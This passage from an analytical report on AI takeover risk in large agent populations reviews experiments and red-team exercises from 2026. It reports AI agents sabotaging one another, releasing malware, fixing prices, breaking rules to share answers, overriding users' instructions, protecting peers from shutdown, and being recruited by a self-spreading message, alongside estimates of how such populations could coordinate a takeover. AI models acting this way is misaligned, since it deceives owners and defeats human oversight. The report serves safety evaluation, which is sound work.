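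Theory favours the single agent, under a condition that large projects break. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, start from the fact that an agent's message is made from what that agent knows. If Y is the right answer, C is everything one agent could read, and M is a message based on C, then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I is the amount of information that one thing carries about another. Passing messages can lose information about the answer but cannot create any, so one agent that makes perfect use of C should do at least as well as a group working from summaries of it. Tran and Kiela tested this on questions that require chaining several facts together, with the same number of reasoning tokens for single agents and groups. Single agents came first or statistically tied for first at every budget except the smallest, 100 tokens,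 which was too little for useful reasoning.

The argument fails when one agent cannot make good use of all the information it has. Tran and Kiela accept that groups can catch up when the material is too long or too noisy for one agent to handle well. Each agent in Agensh could take in at most 272,000 tokens at once, far too few to hold the code of a program like PHP. A group can take in more of the code at once because each member reads a different part.

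OpenAI has published a plot in which its models' success on open mathematics problems rises roughly with the logarithm of the computing they use. *Ecology of AI Agents* points out that OpenAI does not say whether the extra computing went into longer reasoning, more agents or both. In OpenAI's tests of up to 16 agents, total token use grew more slowly than the number of agents, so the number of agents is a poor proxy for computing.

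The fair comparison depends on what limits the population. If people would detect and stop an attempt within days, we should compare one agent with many under the same deadline, as in Agensh. If the population has a fixed stock of chips, we should hold total computing fixed and test whether many agents do better than a few that think for longer. Evaluators need both results because a real population would be short of both time and computing.

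Neither comparison isolates the gain from working together. To isolate it, a researcher would compare n agents that can communicate with n agents that cannot, giving both groups the same amount of compute. The experiment would also need a fair way to choose among the isolated agents' results. Kim and colleagues' independent groups had none, because the program joined their answers without comparing them or taking a vote. The next section describes Anthropic's comparison of a coordinated group with independent agents.

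The model, tools, instructions and amount of human help should also stay the same, and every group size needs several runs. Even then, the result applies only to one way of organising agents. The software company Cursor used two swarm designs to rebuild the SQLite database. The newer one reached 80 percent in four hours, while the older one got so tangled that staff had to pause it before the second hour. A low score from a thousand agents may therefore reflect poor organisation, and a better design could raise it without changing the model.

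### Ten thousand agents on the Navier–Stokes problem

The largest reported group of agents on a single problem had about 10,000 members. These agents, run by OpenAI, worked on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow under these equations could break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. In September 2026, the agents proved that it can. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that they found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to put it into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

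Work on the problem used about 130 billion output tokens and 2.7 million messages between agents. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reported that OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". If the successful group accounted for all the tokens and messages, each agent wrote about 13 million tokens and sent about 270 messages, or one message for every 48,000 tokens. Agents that communicate so rarely can spend nearly all their effort on the mathematics. Kim and colleagues' groups could not, because their whole budget was 4,800 tokens.

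The run shows that thousands of agents can work on one hard problem for days without coordination overhead halting them. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* gives further evidence from Cursor, where a system of many thousands of agents ran for a week and wrote most of the code for a web browser.

But we cannot conclude that OpenAI needed 10,000 agents for Navier–Stokes, because it reports no run with 100 or 1,000 agents on that problem. We also have some reason to doubt it, since nearly 100 agents settled a long-standing question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. OpenAI had included that question among its "easier" problems, though, so Navier–Stokes may still have required a larger group.

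Several other things changed during the run. OpenAI gave the agents the Euler solution to build on, moved agents over from other problems, and switched to a further-trained version of the model. People chose which groups would look for a proof and which for a disproof. They then used OpenAI's Codex to collect the best ideas from each group and passed them to others, including the group that succeeded. Any of these may have mattered more than the number of agents.

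Mathematics also suits large groups of agents unusually well. A wrong proof wastes only computing time, and one correct proof is enough because a computer can verify it. Failures matter more in a takeover attempt because, as in the earlier break-in example, a single failure can lead defenders to stop the rest.

### From a thousand agents to millions

The headcount estimates put AI populations in the millions, thousands of times more agents than in Agensh. Four million agents could divide into roughly 4,000 groups of 1,024. With enough chips, each group could repeat the pandoc experiment, so the population could rebuild about 4,000 programs of that difficulty in six hours, each to about the same 55 percent standard. This is the safest inference from Agensh to populations of that size because it requires no assumption about how larger groups perform. A takeover attempt would probably include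 many jobs that can run side by side, such as looking for weaknesses in different computer networks, so doing thousands of jobs at once is a large gain by itself.

The gain from putting four million agents on one job is much harder to estimate. Growing from 1,024 agents to about four million takes 12 doublings. If each doubling added between 1.4 and 2.4 points, as on pandoc so far, the pass rate would reach 72 to 84 percent. If adding agents beyond 1,024 gained nothing, it would stay at 55 percent. The data are compatible with both outcomes, and the extrapolation multiplies the group size by about 4,000, while the whole experiment covers a factor of only 1,024.

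In principle, a larger population need not do worse than a smaller one. If four million agents would get in one another's way, most of them could stay idle or work on something else. The population would then do as well as its best subgroup, if the agents could recognise when to step aside. Nearly half the agents in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* stepped aside without being told to.

The Agensh system could not run with four million agents, however. It forwards each new post on the shared board to every other agent. If 1,024 agents post once each, that makes about a million deliveries, and if four million do, it makes about 16 trillion. An agent that opens the board also sees at most the latest 2,000 posts. That is about two posts per agent in the largest group tested, but only one for every 2,000 agents in a population of four million. A population that large would need layers of subgroups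 that pass summaries to one another. In OpenAI's run, people and Codex did part of this work, and agents acting without permission would have to do it themselves.

Kim and colleagues tested mostly groups of up to four agents, and sometimes up to nine. They concluded that on a fixed budget, each agent can do too little reasoning once a group exceeds three or four. They left open whether much larger groups would develop specialised roles without instructions. The agents in Agensh did, and their scores kept rising as the group grew, although their total computing grew too. Groups a thousand times larger still could do better or worse than these results suggest.

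The kind of task also limits what we can infer. Agents rebuilding pandoc can compare their work with the original any number of times, nobody is trying to stop them, and people have set up their servers and message channels. They also get credit for every test they pass, whereas a break-in that completes 55 percent of its steps may achieve nothing. There is even less evidence on how group size affects attacks on computer systems, because OpenAI's published results stop at 16 agents.

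## Red-team exercises on groups of agents at Microsoft and Anthropic

In the scaling experiments, all the agents worked towards one goal and nobody tried to trick or stop them. A real AI population would also have to cope with deception, rivalry and agents that work for different people. Red-team exercises, which deliberately try to make a system fail or misbehave to learn how it does, can test for this. Microsoft and Anthropic each published such exercises on groups of agents in 2026. At Microsoft, one hostile message caused a whole test group of ordinary agents to spread an attack. At Anthropic, agents running on the same model made the same mistakes, fixed prices and sabotaged their rivals, although the newer models were often better at working together.

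### One message, six agents

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes tests on an internal platform where more than 100 agents, each acting for a particular person, had been running for weeks. The agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and versions of GPT-5, with different instructions and memories, and a timer activated each one every few minutes. They could post in a public forum, send private messages, arrange meetings, pay one another and trade goods. The platform already had some safeguards. Agents voted on one another's posts, agents with low scores lost access to certain tools, and every agent had to wait 30 minutes between posts.

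The first attack was a self-spreading message, similar to a computer worm. The testers sent it to one agent as a game, asking the agent to hand over its owner's private wallet data and pass the message on. All six agents in the test group did so, and each chose the next recipient itself. The message returned to the first agent and kept circulating for over twelve minutes, until the agents reached their action limits. By then it had used more than 100 model calls, at the expense of the agents' owners.

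A week later, *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents* (Huang, Payne et al., 2026) said that single messages had spread through more than 100 agents. The original report supports a spread through only six agents, and the larger figure may come from the size of the platform.

The discrepancy matters because a result from six agents is weak evidence about a hundred. Six successes out of six are compatible with each agent having a 99 percent chance of forwarding the message, but also with a 61 percent chance, which would produce that result about one time in 20. A message passed from one agent to the next would get through 100 agents about 37 percent of the time at the higher rate and almost never at the lower one.

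The worm also complicates the idea of propensity. The first section expressed the chance of a takeover as a sum over k, the number of instances that join an attempt. Some of those instances may have no goal of their own. Microsoft's six agents had none, and they helped the attacker because another agent asked them to. A population with very few hostile instances could therefore still produce a large k. A person wrote the worm's message, so the test is evidence about how easily agents can be recruited, not about whether an agent would start recruiting.

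### Rumours, false witnesses and go-betweens

Microsoft's testers found three other kinds of failure that appear only when agents interact. In the first, they manipulated one trusted agent into posting a false claim that another agent was behaving suspiciously, then nudged a few others to upvote the post and comment on it. The thread grew to 299 comments from 42 agents, and the agent that posted the claim wrote 108 of them. Several agents invented supporting evidence. One objected that the thread was "a vibes-based witch hunt" and received more downvotes than upvotes. Since low scores restrict an agent's tools, such a rumour could in principle cause the agents that resist it to lose access to tools.

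In another attack, the testers set up three accounts with official-sounding names, which separately contacted agents about a fictitious audit. Each account offered the other two as witnesses. Checking with a second source, normally a sensible precaution, did not help because the attacker controlled every available source. Some agents refused, including one that wrote "a chorus is not a credential", but many disclosed details of their private conversations, and one added the attacker's text to its own standing instructions.

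In the last attack, the testers used one agent as a go-between, asking it to help another agent settle in and to report back on what it learned. The go-between wrote its own friendly questions, so the target saw no trace of the testers. Over five messages, the target gave away its owner's medical schedule, pharmacy, emergency contact and disability accommodation.

In this last failure, neither agent's owner could have seen the whole attack. Only someone tracing messages across the network could connect its parts, which Microsoft could do because it ran the entire platform. When agents from many companies communicate by email and other public channels, no single defender holds all the records.

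### Early resistance

A few agents became more cautious without being told to. One began posting regular warnings about suspicious content, although its only relevant instruction was a general one to protect its owner's private data. Another wrote a privacy manifesto that became one of the forum's top posts. Other agents later echoed its wording when they refused attacks that had previously worked, and new agents adopted the same norms before they had faced any attacks.

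We do not know how much protection this gave, because Microsoft Research does not report how many agents resisted or how far the attacks' success rate fell. Still, the exercise shows that an agent's resistance can depend on what it has read from other agents, so testing the same model by itself could give a different result. The forum carried both the false rumour and the warnings, and it could presumably also carry a norm of evading human oversight, though nobody tested that.

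### What a small live exercise can prove

An exercise with far fewer agents shows that results depend heavily on how persistent the testers are. In February 2026, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave twenty AI researchers two weeks to break six agents (*Agents of Chaos*, 2026). Four ran on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6, and each had its own virtual machine, email account and access to a chat server. The researchers found at least ten significant security breaches. In one, an outsider persuaded an agent to adopt rules that the outsider could edit later, and the agent shared them with a second agent without being asked. But when a researcher made similar requests to two agents, one warned the other that the requests looked like manipulation, and they agreed on a stricter policy.

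Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that serious vulnerabilities exist, which requires only one example. They did not try to estimate how often agents fail, and they did not record every unsuccessful attempt, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from their results.

Failed attacks are weak evidence of safety. Several researchers failed to impersonate an agent's owner before one of them succeeded. Another researcher tried repeatedly to make an agent broadcast a malicious message to other agents, and it refused every time. All six of Microsoft's agents forwarded the malicious messages they received, but the models and messages were different, so the two results are compatible.

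The breaches also depended on a permissive set-up. The security recommendations for OpenClaw, the software that ran the agents, advise against giving untrusted people direct access to an agent's chat channels. Shapira and colleagues note in a later version of the paper that they did not follow these recommendations. The exercise is therefore better evidence about careless deployments than about careful ones, though a large population will probably include many agents that were deployed carelessly.

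### 45 agents looking for software flaws

The scaling experiments did not show how much agents gain from communicating. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) compares agents that could communicate with agents that could not at finding security flaws, a task that matters for takeover capability. The Frontier Red Team gave 45 agents the same instructions, a virtual machine each and a shared forum, and asked them to find flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided whether each reported flaw was new and real.

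The group found 266 flaws when it ran on Claude Mythos Preview and 41 when it ran on Claude Opus 4.8. The same number of agents thus found 6.5 times as many flaws with the stronger model, although the two runs may not have used equal amounts of computing. For comparison, Anthropic ran independent Mythos Preview agents, each assigned to a particular part of the code:

| | Agents sharing a forum | Independent agents |
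|---|---|---|
| Where they searched | Anywhere in the 15 projects | Assigned places in each project's core code |
| Tokens used | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Flaws found | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens per flaw | About 100,000 | About 310,000 |

The communicating agents look three times as efficient as the independent agents, but about half the flaws they found were outside the core code, where the independent agents were not looking. Anthropic judges the two methods comparable in tokens per flaw when only flaws in the core code are counted.

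A rough calculation supports this. The group found flaws at a fairly steady rate, so it would have found about 64 with 6.5 million tokens. If half of those were in core code, the group would have found about 32 there, compared with 21 for the independent agents. With one run of each kind, chance could easily produce a gap of that size.

The experiment therefore does not show that communication made the agents better at finding flaws in a given piece of code. The group may have done better because it could search wherever flaws were easiest to find. The agents also built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, and Anthropic predicts that such specialisation will eventually beat uncoordinated searching. Testing that prediction would require the equal-computing comparison from the previous section, with both groups searching the same code.

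The group and the independent agents found only 12 flaws in common. The group missed 9 of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found, even after using four times as many tokens, so many more flaws probably remained undiscovered. An attacker with spare computing power would benefit from using both methods.

### Agents that depend on one another's work

When agents search for flaws, one agent's mistake does not spoil another's work. Anthropic also tested a task where the parts have to fit together, asking groups of 10 to 80 agents to spend 12 hours building a fantasy game. Agents proposed changes to the shared code, which counted only once the group had merged them. Larger groups merged a smaller share of their changes, and the share fell most steeply for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. In groups of 80, these models proposed 876 and 980 changes respectively but merged few of them, often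 because the changes clashed and the agents abandoned them.

Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but mainly because the typical agent kept to files it had written almost entirely itself. Only Sonnet 5 shared files extensively and still merged its work. Anthropic tried letting the agents form their own teams, giving them set roles, and putting one agent in charge as chief executive, and found little difference between the three arrangements.

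All the games were bad. They ran at unplayable speeds, and their interfaces were nearly incomprehensible. The agents in Agensh could check their work against an existing program, but there is no such check for whether a game is fun. The experiment therefore shows much more about how well agents combine their work than about what they could build with a clear target.

### Conformity and price-fixing

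Agents built on the same model also tend to make the same choices. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their copy of the code the same name. When Anthropic asked a group to make something impressive, over half the agents built one of two kinds of program. Agents working on similar projects ran into similar failures, though they could have warned one another.

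Conformity can hurt a group's performance when its agents compete for something scarce. In another experiment, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They flooded it with automatic requests, up to 30 a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. Copies with shared blind spots make fewer distinct attempts than you would expect from their number, as argued in the first section. Here the copies also got in one another's way, so adding more of them could reduce what the group achieved.

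The same tendency can help agents cooperate against other people's interests. Anthropic put three to eight agents in a simulated market where they sold the same product, paid the same wholesale price and each aimed to maximise its own profit. In standard theory, sellers in such a market undercut one another until the price falls close to cost. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, they still matched prices to the penny by reading the public listings.

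The evidence of collusion is stronger for the runs with a private channel. Identical sellers in a competitive market would also charge the same price, so matching prices show collusion only if they stay well above cost, and Anthropic reports no price levels. Customers lost out, but whether the sellers acted against their owners' wishes is debatable, since an owner may be happy with higher profits.

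The runs without a private channel still suggest that overseers may not be able to prevent coordination by blocking or reading agents' messages, because agents that can see the results of one another's actions may not need messages. But price-matching is a very simple form of coordination. A takeover would require agents to time their actions and divide up the work, which is much harder to do through public signals alone.

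The agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others but everyone loses if all do it. Although they could communicate, they all settled on betraying one another at the same time, and their total reward collapsed. This shows that similar agents do not reliably cooperate, even when cooperation would benefit them all. The next section covers other researchers' more detailed studies of collusion and conformity.

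### Trusting the wrong agent, ignoring the right one

To test how well agents cope with liars, Anthropic gave one agent 10 to 15 decisions to make, such as which of two routes to take. The agent could not observe the options itself, so it relied on reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. Nobody told the agent that a scout might be unreliable, but the reports overlapped, so it could catch the liar by noticing contradictions. Newer models generally did better. When the scout lied more often, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62 percent, while Claude Mythos 5 stayed near 85 percent.

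A second test required the opposite skill. Groups of four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option, but each agent also had private facts, which together favoured the better one. The agents discussed the choice and then voted. Anthropic ran 400 discussions per model. A majority voted for the better option about 85 percent of the time in groups of Mythos 5, compared with 17 to 36 percent in groups of the other models. A single agent with all the facts nearly always chose the better option.

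If four agents voted by tossing coins, the better option would win a majority in about 31 percent of votes. Most of the models did little better than that, or worse, although the group had all the information it needed to answer correctly. One agent with the same information could have done better than the group.

Agents cannot solve both problems by becoming more suspicious, because an agent that trusts nobody will ignore the one colleague who has the decisive fact. People handle this partly through reputations, courts and peer review. Anthropic argues that agents do not yet have working equivalents. Microsoft's exercise gives a reason to be careful in building them, since its attackers exploited the platform's voting system.

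The jump to 85 percent also suggests that poor coordination can't be relied on as a lasting protection. An estimate based on the other models would have missed most of what a group of Mythos 5 agents can do.

### Conflicting goals on a shared server

Anthropic's most widely reported experiment gave three copies of the same model conflicting tasks on a shared machine. Each copy had to convert the same Python program into a different language (Go, Rust or TypeScript). The copies started with no information about each other. Anthropic based the experiment on behaviour it had seen in real use, and ran it 120 times per model, with each run lasting four hours.

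With every model tested, the agents soon treated the others' changes as deliberate obstruction and began to sabotage them. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote programs that repeatedly shut down rivals' work, and released self-replicating malware, some of it disguised as another agent's. Some runs ended when one agent locked the others out, some when all but one gave up, and some when the agents agreed to a truce. Other runs never reached a settlement.

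The endings varied by model. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or stayed unsettled. With Mythos 5, 98 percent of runs ended in a truce, often after the agents had cleaned up their malicious code and asked a person to step in. But not every run that ended in a truce was peaceful. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent won by force and later reversed what it had done.

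In TechRadar's *Why are ‘paranoid’ Claude agents launching a turf war*, a sceptical Seemant Sehgal, head of the security firm BreachLock, called conflict "a foreseeable outcome" when autonomous systems have competing objectives and the means to act. He is right that the set-up made some conflict inevitable, since the agents could not all succeed. But the same set-up led to lockouts with some models and truces with another, so it did not determine how the conflict would end.

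Whether a truce is good news depends on how the agents reach it. Most developers would want the agents to stop and ask a person. In several Mythos 5 runs, however, the agents settled the matter themselves by holding a contest to see which version of the program performed best, and the losers gave up the tasks their users had set. The Rust agent's reasoning shows that it looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. Nobody was harmed, but the agents had replaced their users' instructions with their own agreement. A population attempting a takeover would also need to be able to settle its disputes without people.

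Conflict between agents causes damage and also lowers their joint capability. Three agents that spend hours locking one another out are not doing their task of converting a program, and a population divided in this way would be less able to act against people. A model that ends such conflicts more readily is therefore safer on a shared server but more capable as part of a hostile group.

Takeover capability assumes that every instance is trying for the same outcome, so estimates of it should exclude conflict over incompatible goals, which belongs under propensity to act together. They should still include failures to merge code, share facts or avoid overloading a common system, because these can occur among agents with the same goal. The game and voting experiments are therefore more directly relevant to takeover capability than the sabotage is.

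### From a test to a deployed population

Microsoft's tests identify kinds of failure without saying how common they are. Some of Anthropic's do produce rates, such as the 98 percent of runs that ended in a truce, but these apply only to the situation that the testers built. For a deployed population, the expected number of failures per day is the sum, over every kind of situation s, of

(number of times s arises per day) × (chance of failure in s).

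A red-team exercise can estimate the chance of failure in one situation, but not how often that situation arises. Suppose three million Mythos 5 agents are at work, and each has a conflict like the one in Anthropic's exercise once in 10,000 days. Each conflict involves three agents, so there would be 100 conflicts a day, of which about two would end without a truce. If each agent had such a conflict every 100 days, about 200 a day would end without a truce. The difference comes entirely from how people use the agents, and companies would have to monitor real deployments to measure how often these conflicts arise.

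The testers also usually create situations where they expect trouble, so failure rates may be higher in a red-team exercise than in ordinary work. But a hostile agent would seek out the same weak points, so the worst situations may be more informative than the average ones for estimating takeover capability.

Another limit is that people decided how many agents took part. Anthropic varied the size of its groups in the game experiment, but no group could add members during a run, and Microsoft's worm spread only among existing agents. An agent that could rent computers and start more copies of itself would not face that limit. A later section discusses a proposal to run red-team exercises on populations that can grow. The largest group in the Microsoft and Anthropic exercises was a platform of just over 100 agents, and the tests there usually involved only some of them.

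## Whether separate instances act together

Takeover capability assumes that every instance joins the attempt, so it is usually an upper bound on what a population is likely to achieve. The gap between the bound and the likely result depends on how many instances would join without being told to. In experiments from 2026, agents coordinated without instructions on simple matters, such as where to leave a forbidden answer or what price to charge. They often coordinated badly when they served different users or had to divide up work, and a committed minority won over few of the others.

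### Why copies might coordinate without communicating

The argument for coordination between copies usually starts from the prisoner's dilemma, in which two ordinary players betray each other. Exact copies, however, will make the same choice, so the only possible outcomes are mutual cooperation and mutual betrayal, and both players prefer cooperation.

The copies need not be exact. Suppose mutual cooperation pays each player 3, mutual betrayal pays 1, and a lone betrayer gets 5 while its victim gets nothing. An agent that expects its partner to make the same choice with probability p can expect

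3p from cooperating, and p + 5(1 − p) from betraying.

Cooperation pays better once p exceeds 5/7, or about 71 percent.

Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. An agent that follows evidential decision theory treats its own choice as evidence of what its copy will do, while one that follows causal decision theory ignores the correlation because its choice does not cause the copy's. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic finding that more capable models tend to view evidential decision theory more favourably.

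The counter-argument is that instances are rarely exact copies. They have different instructions, owners and tasks, and after a few hours they have read different things. An instance doing a shop's accounts and another reviewing a bank's code may have no common problem to reason about, even if they reason in the same way.

Kundu and colleagues tested nine models on the prisoner's dilemma. Without any information about how similar their partner was, eight of them betrayed it essentially every time. The researchers then gave each model a similarity score for its partner, from 0 to 100 percent. Six models always betrayed at 0 percent and always cooperated at 100 percent, reaching full cooperation at scores between 60 and 80 percent. GPT-5.4 mini betrayed its partner at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at a score of 80 percent, where it did so 70 percent of the time, and it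 never cooperated at 100 percent.

So some models accept the argument, but in these tests they needed someone to tell them they were similar. This may be why Anthropic's agents, described in the previous section, all ended up betraying one another. The information does not have to be true, since Gemini and Claude also responded to scores that were random noise. A hostile instance could presumably exploit this by telling others they think alike.

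Cooperation became much harder with more than two players, and the theory gives one reason. Suppose each partner would follow an agent's change of strategy with probability b. Kundu and colleagues prove that in a stable group of n agents, each gets within

R × (1 − b^(n−1))

of the best result they could reach by all choosing alike, where R is the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs. For b = 0.95, the shortfall is at most 5 percent of R with two agents, but it could be over 99 percent with a hundred. This is a worst case that treats the partners as following independently. Copies that tend to follow together could do better.

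### Meeting on a wiki

Copies can also coordinate when the same option seems obvious to each of them. In the same way, two people who must meet in a city but haven't arranged a place may both go to the main railway station. Such an option is called a Schelling point, after the economist Thomas Schelling.

*More than Independent* (Tan, Olhava et al., 2026) tested whether copies of one model find Schelling points when they are breaking a rule. The experiment was based on a real incident in May and June 2026, when AI agents made about 17,000 edits to a German public wiki, mainly to help one another with their tasks, although they were meant to have read-only internet access. In the experiment, up to 128 copies took the same four-question quiz, each with the answers to two questions in its private notes. They shared a wiki with no search function or list of pages, so a copy could find another's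 answer only by guessing the page's exact title. The instructions forbade sharing answers or using anyone else's, and did not mention that the other players were copies.

Tan and colleagues counted how often a copy that lacked an answer found it on another's page and used it. Averaged over five models, this happened 17 percent of the time with 2 copies, 39 percent with 16 and 56 percent with 128. The main reason is simple. If each of h copies posts the answer under a certain title with probability q, a copy that looks there finds it with probability

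1 − (1 − q)^h.

For q = 0.2, the probability is 20 percent when one copy posts and 83 percent when eight do. Shared habits help here because one match is enough, whereas in the break-in example they reduced the number of distinct attempts.

Tests on pairs predicted the results for groups of up to 16 copies to within about 2 percentage points. With 64 and 128 copies, the typical error grew to 7 points, and most models colluded more than predicted. Copies in large groups also responded to what others had written. For example, copies of Gemma 3 27B posted more answers after reading a longer page. Evaluators who test only pairs could therefore underestimate collusion in large groups.

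The same experiment also supports the counter-argument. When Tan and colleagues mixed Gemma with Qwen3-8B, the mixed groups colluded less than the weighted average for groups of each model alone, because the two models favoured different titles. A population drawn from several companies may therefore coordinate less well than its size suggests. All the copies also had the same quiz and, apart from their notes, the same instructions. According to the counter-argument, real deployments lack this uniformity.

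With 128 copies, the collusion rate also varied by model, from 13 percent for Qwen3-32B to 93 percent for Gemma, and more capable models did not collude more. In groups of 16, Claude Opus 4.6 never colluded under the rule against sharing, but did so 55 percent of the time when the researchers removed that rule. The model could coordinate but obeyed the rule, so its good behaviour is weak evidence about its capability.

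Finding one matching page is easier than most coordination tasks. Tan and colleagues cite work by Yuan and colleagues in which larger groups did worse when every agent had to pick the same target at once. Thinking alike also hurts agents when they need to do different things. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents could complete eight jobs if at least six of them chose one service and at least two chose another. With two of the models, groups whose members all received the same number did much worse than groups whose members received different numbers, although the agents chose each service about equally often overall.

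### Price-fixing between four sellers

Economists have long studied coordination without messages in markets. In 2020 Calvano and colleagues showed that simple learning programs, given only their own past results, learned to keep prices above the competitive level. Fish and colleagues found the same in 2024 with GPT-4 agents told only to maximise long-run profit. Small changes in the wording of the instructions affected how high prices went. Assad and colleagues found evidence in real markets too. In German local markets with two petrol stations, margins rose after both stations adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

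In most of this work, every seller used the same program, but *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tested a mix. Four sellers, using cheap models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek with minimal reasoning, set prices for 200 rounds. They could not communicate, but each could see the others' past prices. Competition would bring the price to 1.33, while a monopolist would charge 2.05. Each seller had a strong incentive to undercut the others, because cutting its price to 1.50 while they charged 2.05 would raise its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 per round.

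Lee's collusion index is 0 percent when sellers earn the competitive profit and 100 percent when they earn as much as a monopolist would. It falls below zero when they earn less than the competitive profit.

| Sellers | Collusion index | Average price | Runs with a stable price, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% | 1.91 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 72% | 2.29 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 | 14 |
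| Four GPT | −15% | 2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 2.08 | 20 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% | 1.56 | 16 |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 | 5 |

Collusion depended more on which models took part than on whether they were the same. It averaged 40 percent in the markets with four copies of one model and 31 percent in the mixed markets, a difference that chance could explain. The market with one of each model colluded much less than the average market of copies, as the counter-argument predicts, but the difference was not statistically significant after Lee's correction for testing seven mixtures.

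One sign that copies think alike is that every Gemini seller in every run opened at exactly 3.00, and every Claude seller at exactly 2.50. In 4 of the 20 all-Gemini runs, the price stayed at 3.00, so high that each seller earned less than half of what it would have earned under competition. The agents nonetheless described this shared price as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

High prices alone are weak evidence of a cartel. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, argue that sellers are colluding only if they would punish a member that cheats. To test this, they copied a running market, forced one seller in the copy to cut its price, and compared its rival's response with what happened in the original. Of nine language models prompted but not trained for pricing, only one punished the cut. Most of the cartel-like prices came from fixed habits that did not respond to the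 market. Punishment was also uncommon in Lee's data, where after the first 30 rounds Gemini and Claude sellers answered a new undercut with a price cut only about one time in five.

Customers pay the same whether sellers collude or merely share a habit. The difference matters for takeover because defenders would interfere, and agents that merely share a habit would have no reason to adjust to one another in response. The sellers may also have been doing just what their owners would want, as in Anthropic's market experiment.

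### Different users and divided responsibility

Most deployed instances work for different people. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent serving several users with a team in which each user had their own agent. The users' requests competed for something scarce, such as computing time or clinic appointments, but left room for compromise. The teams did worse on average in all four settings.

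In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared a budget for running jobs overnight. A single Claude Opus 5 agent serving everyone achieved 64 percent of the best possible result. Separate Opus 5 agents achieved 30 percent when they could message one another and 7 percent when they could not. Many agents in the larger teams did nothing. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 percent in teams of four to 10 percent in teams of sixteen, so the average number of active agents fell from about 2.6 to 1.6. The two team sizes used different scenarios, which may explain part of the drop. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent several times per run.

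This supports the view that having different owners makes instances less likely to act together. But the teams failed at fairly ordinary cooperation, and small changes to their set-up often fixed the problem. In the clinic setting, where agents had to find urgent patients a place in a full calendar, three extra instructions raised the Opus 5 team's success rate from 70.5 to 95.3 percent, above the single agent's 84.3. In the job-running setting, adding a leader improved the Claude teams' results at every team size. In a takeover attempt, one persuasive instance might give the others such instructions.

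Agents can also fail to act together against a danger. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked either a single agent or a team of one manager and eight programmers to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up.

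Teams usually gave up more than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A result from one task therefore does not predict how a team will behave on another.

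On the sepsis task, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams across the five models. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem to someone else. Team members tested the whole program less often, noticed harm less often, and were less likely to fix it when they did. Once the researchers accounted for these three behaviours, the gap shrank to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant. On the news task, the link between these behaviours and the gap was clear only for Opus 4.7. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for safety and have the manager write a safety specification.

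An agent that keeps to its own task is less likely to join another agent's takeover plot, but also less likely to stop one. Many proposals for human defence rely on AI instances to watch and report on other instances, and a monitor is of little use if it treats a problem as somebody else's job. A monitor might also deliberately shield another model. Potter and colleagues (2026) call it peer-preservation when models protect other models from shutdown. This behaviour would help a takeover attempt even if the protecting instance knew nothing about the plan.

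### A committed minority

A few hostile instances might recruit others. *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* tests this with groups of 12, 24 and 48 agents that judge security alerts. In each round, agents meet in random pairs, and each either escalates the alert for human review or dismisses it. Each agent remembers its last five meetings. After 15 ordinary rounds, the researchers replace some agents with committed ones that dismiss the alert whatever the evidence.

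They forecast the effect before running the attack, using only the ordinary rounds. From these they measured g(d), the average chance that an agent dismisses an alert when d of its five remembered partners did. If k of the N agents are committed and the rest dismiss with probability m, the chance that a remembered partner dismissed is

φ = [k + (N − k − 1)m] ÷ (N − 1).

The forecast is the value of m that reproduces itself:

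m = Σ C(5, d) × φ^d × (1 − φ)^(5−d) × g(d), summed over d from 0 to 5,

where C(5, d) is the number of ways to choose d meetings out of five. The table gives the share of decisions by the ordinary agents that were dismissals.

| Group size | Committed agents | Forecast | Observed |
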